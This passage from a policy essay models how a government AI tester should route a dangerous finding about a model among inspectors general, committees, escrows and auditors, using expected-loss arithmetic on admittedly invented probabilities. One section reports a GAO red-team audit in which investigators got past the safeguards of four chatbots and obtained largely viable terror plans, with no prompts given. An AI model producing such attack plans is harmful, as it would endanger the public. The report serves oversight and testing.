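| 1 | 30% | 5% | 35 | 55 |
| 2 | 9% | 9.75% | 18.75 | 57.75 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 14.3% | 17.0 | 74.0 |
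| 4 | 0.8% | 18.5% | 19.4 | 93.6 |

If a leak is as bad as suppression, she should tell three people. The best number drops from two to one when a leak is about 4.4 times as bad as suppression, and telling one person is better than telling nobody until a leak is 14 times as bad.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured them for a committee or an inspector general. The difference between two recipients and three is too small to rely on. The drop from 35 to 18.75 when she adds a second recipient is much larger and would remain even if the numbers changed a fair amount. She can also reduce the harm of a leak by leaving out the method, which lets her tell more people.

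The calculation fails if the recipients aren't independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the person who appointed them all wants the finding buried, and that they all obey. Otherwise, each independently buries it with probability 12.5%. Each recipient still suppresses reports 30% of the time, so studying them separately would not reveal the connection. But the probability that three recipients all suppress the finding rises from 2.7% to 20.2%. If a leak counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from telling three is 34.4, hardly better than telling one. Telling two is best, with an expected loss of 31.

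Several recipients can be compromised at once if they depend on the same person or funder. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 US inspectors general in one night. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice, but did not reinstate them. A tester who took her finding to inspectors general in three departments might therefore have three recipients who all feared dismissal by the same president. Three outside evaluators paid by one developer can be compromised in a similar way.

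She can also tell one recipient, wait a few days, and go to another only if nothing has happened. Both still suppress the finding 9% of the time, but the second recipient hears about it in only 30% of cases, so the chance of a leak falls from 9.75% to about 6.4%. The expected loss is 15.4 if a leak counts as a loss of 100 and 41.1 if it counts as 500, which is better than anything in the table. This takes time, though, and she has to be able to tell when a recipient is suppressing her report. She may not be able to, because investigators often won't discuss their cases.

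### Dividing the evidence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999) asked in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* whether two regulators would do better than one at Tirole's problem of a supervisor who sells his silence. In their model, a company has two secrets that affect its profits. A single regulator who learns both knows what his silence is worth and can bargain accordingly. If each regulator can learn only one secret, each has to bargain without knowing what the other has found or how much the company still has to hide, so corrupt deals are harder to make and less profitable.

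A testing agency could do this by having one team measure what a model can do while another, under a different boss, reads the developer's files. The developer would then have to corrupt two officials who can't coordinate the bribes they demand. The drawback is that neither team sees all the evidence. In variant B, the tester discovered the developer's lie because she had both her test results and the engineers' files. If the work had been divided, each team might have found nothing unusual in its half.

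The agency could instead give both teams everything. In the earlier example, silence was worth $3 million to the developer and disguising a payment cost $300,000, so the agency had to offer a single official at least $2.7 million to be sure of an honest report. If two officials hold the same evidence, the developer has to bribe both and disguise two payments, so a reward of $1.2 million each is enough. No civil service would pay that much either, so the agency would still need audits and punishments, but they wouldn't have to be as strong. However, twice as many people could leak the evidence.

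Neither arrangement helps if the two officials trust each other enough to collude in taking bribes to stay silent. If both are honest, the second team adds expense and some disputes over who does what.

### Escrow

Many people are willing to accuse a powerful colleague only if someone else has done so first. In *Information Escrows*, Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic (2012) suggested letting victims of harassment deposit complaints with a trusted intermediary, who keeps each complaint sealed until someone else deposits one against the same person. The intermediary then sends both to the authorities. Callisto, a nonprofit, later used the same idea to build a reporting system for sexual assault at American colleges.

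An escrow would help much more with the tester's suspicions about people than with her finding about the model. It would do little for the finding, because the logs already support it and she has only sixteen days. In 1990 an FBI supervisor dismissed Mark Wauck's report about Robert Hanssen's unexplained cash. Seven years later Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying, told the bureau that he suspected Hanssen too. Neither report was strong evidence alone, but an office that matched complaints by name would have connected them.

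The main cost is that a complaint without a match stays sealed, even if it's true. Suppose four other people have seen her superior alter results, and each has a 30% chance of depositing a complaint. The chance that she gets a match is

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%.

If only one other person has seen it, her chance is 30%. Secret programmes try to limit the number of witnesses, so an escrow works worst in the cases where she might need it. She might also feel that she had done her duty by depositing the complaint, and never go to an inspector general.

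The escrow would attract spies, since it would hold a list of everyone their colleagues suspect. A suspect could file a false complaint against himself to see whether it matched another. The intermediary could guard against that by checking each depositor's identity, but would then know who had complained about whom. For classified complaints, the intermediary would also need a clearance, and the government would decide who got one.

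### Investigations that start without a report

If investigators come only after a complaint, the suspect can infer from their arrival that someone complained. In variant C, the superior who removed the tester's result would almost certainly know it was her. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies how an overseer can get information when the suspect can threaten witnesses in advance. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose sometimes opening an investigation when nobody has complained, so that an investigation is weaker evidence of a complaint. A suspect who punishes his staff after every investigation will then punish some who kept quiet, which gives them less reason to keep quiet next time.

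Suppose 10% of test reviews lead to a complaint, and an inspector general investigates every complaint. If she also investigates 10% of the reviews without one, the chance that a given investigation began with a complaint is

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%.

If she investigates 30% of them, it falls to 27%. This makes more work for her, since she has to do 19 or 37 investigations for every 100 reviews instead of 10. Some of that work is useful anyway, because random checks can catch misconduct that nobody dared to report.

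Some evidence suggests that people talk more freely when a complaint doesn't identify them. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker said, so no manager could be sure who had really complained. Under direct questioning, the reporting rates for physical and sexual harassment were each below 2%. With the random complaints, reports of each rose to nearly four times that rate. Garment workers and engineers with security clearances are in very different situations, but both may fear a boss who can guess who spoke.

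Random investigations protect an informant only if investigators ask the same questions every time. An inspector general who asks for one missing result identifies the person who produced it. To avoid this, she would have to request every draft of every report she examines and compare them herself. A superior who already suspects the tester may also punish the tester even if the chance that she was the informant is 27%.

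### Deadlines, both parties and inspectors general

The law lets inspectors general read their agencies' records and subpoena documents from outsiders, but they depend on agency heads to forward their most urgent reports to Congress. It would be safer to send these reports to the agency head and the congressional committees at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 1979 CRITIC, the government's channel for urgent intelligence, used an automated NSA system to deliver each message to every intended recipient at once. Any official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it, so an infiltrator there could still have stopped it.

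The committee's chair and its senior minority member should receive the report together, and each should know that the other has it, so that the chair can't suppress it without anyone knowing. Either can then ask in a closed meeting what the committee is going to do. Each should confirm receipt in writing, and the inspector general should tell the tester the date so she knows when a recipient has gone too long without responding.

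Each deadline needs a default that takes effect automatically if an official misses it. The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard waited eight months for directions that only she could give. Congress could let a complainant who receives no directions within three days use a secure room that the committee has chosen in advance. Under this rule, Congress would occasionally receive a complaint that hadn't been fully checked, or the complainant would use a room that the agency knew was unsafe but hadn't yet reported.

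Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors general have the technical knowledge to examine AI risk management, and suggests a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. A specialist would understand a benchmark log more quickly. But if a single presidential appointee is the only recipient with enough knowledge to assess the tester's report, the tester again depends on one person.

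### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes an official wait before working or lobbying for an interested party. Federal law bars certain procurement officials from taking pay from a contractor for a year after they handled one of its contracts worth more than $10 million. This rule probably wouldn't stop the superior in variant C from joining the developer the week after he edited the report, because a developer that volunteers a model for testing isn't receiving a contract. Congress could extend the rule to officials who test models or decide what goes into the results.

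The wait would make a job less valuable as a bribe, though an official might still hide a finding in return for a job eighteen months later. It would also deter honest recruits, because many of the employers who want to hire model testers are developers. The government could pay people while they wait. If ten testers left CAISI in a year and each received $150,000, the cost would be $1.5 million, or 15% of the unit's budget.

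### Safeguards for a government AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out a fuller system for a hypothetical project in which the US government builds very advanced AI itself. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list. The reports would go to a board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. An official who wanted to hide a dangerous result would have to influence all of them.

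Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the people who estimate risk from those who manage it, because managers who want to go ahead may otherwise influence the estimates. In 1983 the National Research Council recommended distinguishing the two tasks but not separating the staff, since the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would have them meet weekly.

An employee who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would have to resolve the dispute, and the employee could appeal. The employee could also stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case. Anonymity of this kind is easy to provide, but it protects less well when only one engineer could have known the facts. According to the Office of Special Counsel, nobody has yet tested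 whether whistleblower law covers the use of such channels.

Congress would give the board legal power to stop the project from training or using a model. The president could appoint its members much as he appoints those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats and allows no more than three members from one party. That board has less power, because the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. On serious decisions, the AI project's board would need a supermajority to go ahead. Suppose that means four votes out of five, and that each member has a 20% chance of secretly serving someone who wants a dangerous model approved. If the honest members all vote no, the board would approve the model about 0.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% under a simple majority. But a supermajority rule also makes it easier to block a model. If the compromised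 members instead serve a rival country that wants to slow the project down, they need only two votes to do so, and they would have them 26% of the time.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts a similar risk in proposing that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, with longer pauses requiring increasingly senior approval. An infiltrator could abuse this power, but would lose control of the pause within hours. A harder problem is that the president would appoint the board and command most of the other recipients. Senate confirmation and seats for both parties would make the board more independent, but the internal audit and risk teams would still work for the project they were checking.

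### Congress runs its own tests

Congress can avoid depending on executive officials by producing its own findings. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress. The president appoints its head to a single fifteen-year term, usually from names recommended by a congressional commission.

In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without the developers' knowledge, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reported. They randomly assigned two platforms to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past the safeguards and had usable information from each in less than 12 hours. The GAO called the resulting plans largely viable.

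The developers couldn't threaten to withdraw, because nobody had asked for their cooperation. The tests also didn't need a committee chair's approval. Senator Maggie Hassan requested them as the senior minority member of the Joint Economic Committee. She is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee and has promised an early hearing on AI risks.

The findings have serious limits. The GAO tested each model only once, according to FedScoop. It agreed with Anthropic that this was too few tests for statistical significance and that the results couldn't be used to rank the platforms. International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the GAO also didn't measure how much faster the chatbots were than an ordinary internet search, and that it changed some of its checks for safety. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after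 watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that some of the plans contained mistakes, including misplaced roads and a failure to notice high walls. The investigators also added outside research and their own experience.

The tests show that determined investigators could get past the safeguards on four products, but not how much those products would help an attacker who could also use a library. The audit was also slow. It began in December 2025, and by the time the GAO published its report on November 18, 2026, the developers had newer models. OpenAI said its newer model generally refused more of the same requests, but the GAO hasn't checked this.

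Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, described a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to publish at all, in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). The GAO published the results but withheld the prompts and didn't say which platform had produced which plan. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps improve its safeguards. The request is reasonable, and the GAO could meet it privately.

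The GAO's tests can't replace the tester's, because the GAO used products that anyone could buy, with their guardrails on, while she works on an unreleased model. But if a committee suspected that an agency's reports understated its test results, it could ask the GAO to test the same model after release and compare the findings.

### Who receives an audit

Outside auditors can give officials another source of evidence if the developer doesn't control what the auditors see. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the audits start in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would require audits nationally and make the very largest developers hire a verifier licensed by a new under secretary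 in the Commerce Department.

The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the bill's ordinary audit checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, while the verifier judges whether the developer's practices are good enough. An honest auditor could therefore certify that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework was poor.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) send the results to different people.

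| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the full report first | The developer | The developer | The developer and the under secretary, at the same time |
| What officials get | A redacted copy, within 30 days, for the state's emergency agency and attorney general | A redacted copy, within 30 days, for the under secretary, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | A report at least every six months |
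| Who sees what the developer removed | Nobody, unless the state obtains it some other way | The under secretary | The under secretary |

The Illinois law lets the developer decide what to redact. It may remove only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction. But the developer in variant B is dishonest and would be redacting evidence against itself. Even state officials who asked for the report would get the redacted version. The FRONTIER Act is better because a developer that redacts a publication must send the under secretary the full text. However, another clause seems to give the under secretary only a redacted audit report on request, and Congress should clarify this.

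Sending the verifier's report to the developer and the government at once stops the developer from holding it back for a month, but it also warns the developer. A verifier who finds evidence of a lie should be able to tell the under secretary before the developer. The bill's full reports also depend heavily on that one official, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The state attorneys general are more independent, since most are elected and they belong to different parties. But if 20 of them opted in and each had a 5% chance of leaking, there would be a 64% chance of at least one leak, so they are better suited to receive a redacted report than a full one.

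Neither measure routinely sends audit results to legislators. Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the General Assembly, and from 2029 must send it a yearly summary that omits names. The FRONTIER Act provides for a similar summary to Congress. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress would also receive every emergency order that restricts a model, and the GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the industry.

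Both measures bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a more agreeable one next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an experiment with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that this matters. Auditors whom the factories had chosen and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories polluted less. The Commerce Department could assign licensed verifiers to developers in the same way, if enough qualified verifiers exist.

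*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that several private bodies, supervised by government, compete to oversee developers. Competition could produce better methods, and no single body would know everything. A developer could also look for the most lenient body, though the proposal includes safeguards against that.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing audit rules, and the sponsors' summary names SB 315 as a target. If it passed in that form, Illinois officials would probably lose their own right to see audit results and get only what the federal law gave them.

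### The tester and the suspicious aide

In variant D, the person who would usually receive the tester's report seems oddly close to the developer. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance he would leak it, and the other numbers stay the same, including a loss of 100 for a leak. Her expected loss is 80 if she tells only him, 35 if she tells only an inspector general, whom she has no reason to suspect, and 61.5 if she tells both. She should therefore tell only the inspector general. Including the usual recipient is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance that he would leak the report is below about 22%.

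If the compromised recipient is a committee aide, the person reporting can take the finding to an inspector general and ask that it reach the chair and the senior minority member directly. If the recipient works for the inspector general, she can ask for a different investigator. A contractor at CAISI can also go to the GAO, one of the bodies listed in section 4712, after checking that someone there is cleared to hear the finding. An NSA contractor can try the inspector general of the intelligence community. In each case, she should avoid a second recipient who answers to the first.

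The harm from a leak to the developer depends on what else has happened. In variant A the developer already knows what its model can do, so it would learn little except that she is worried. She can report to two or three authorised recipients, though a leak to a foreign service would still be serious. In variant B a leak might lead the developer to destroy its engineers' files, so she should start with one recipient who can secure them and tell others afterwards. In variant C a leak would identify her to her superior, so she should ask the inspector general to request the drafts of several test reports, not just hers.

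Her first message should be short. It can say that a serious result exists, where the original is, and when the trusted partners will get the model. She can supply the evidence once she knows who is reading. If nobody acknowledges the message within three or four days, she should try her next authorised recipient, because she has only sixteen days.

She should report her suspicion about the aide separately, to the committee's security staff or, if she thinks someone is paying him, to the FBI. Her report should contain only what she observed, such as his mentioning a detail that she had told nobody else. He may just have a friend at the company. She shouldn't try to catch him by feeding him a false result, since lying to a federal investigator can be a crime. A false result in the file would also give the developer a reason to dismiss the true one.
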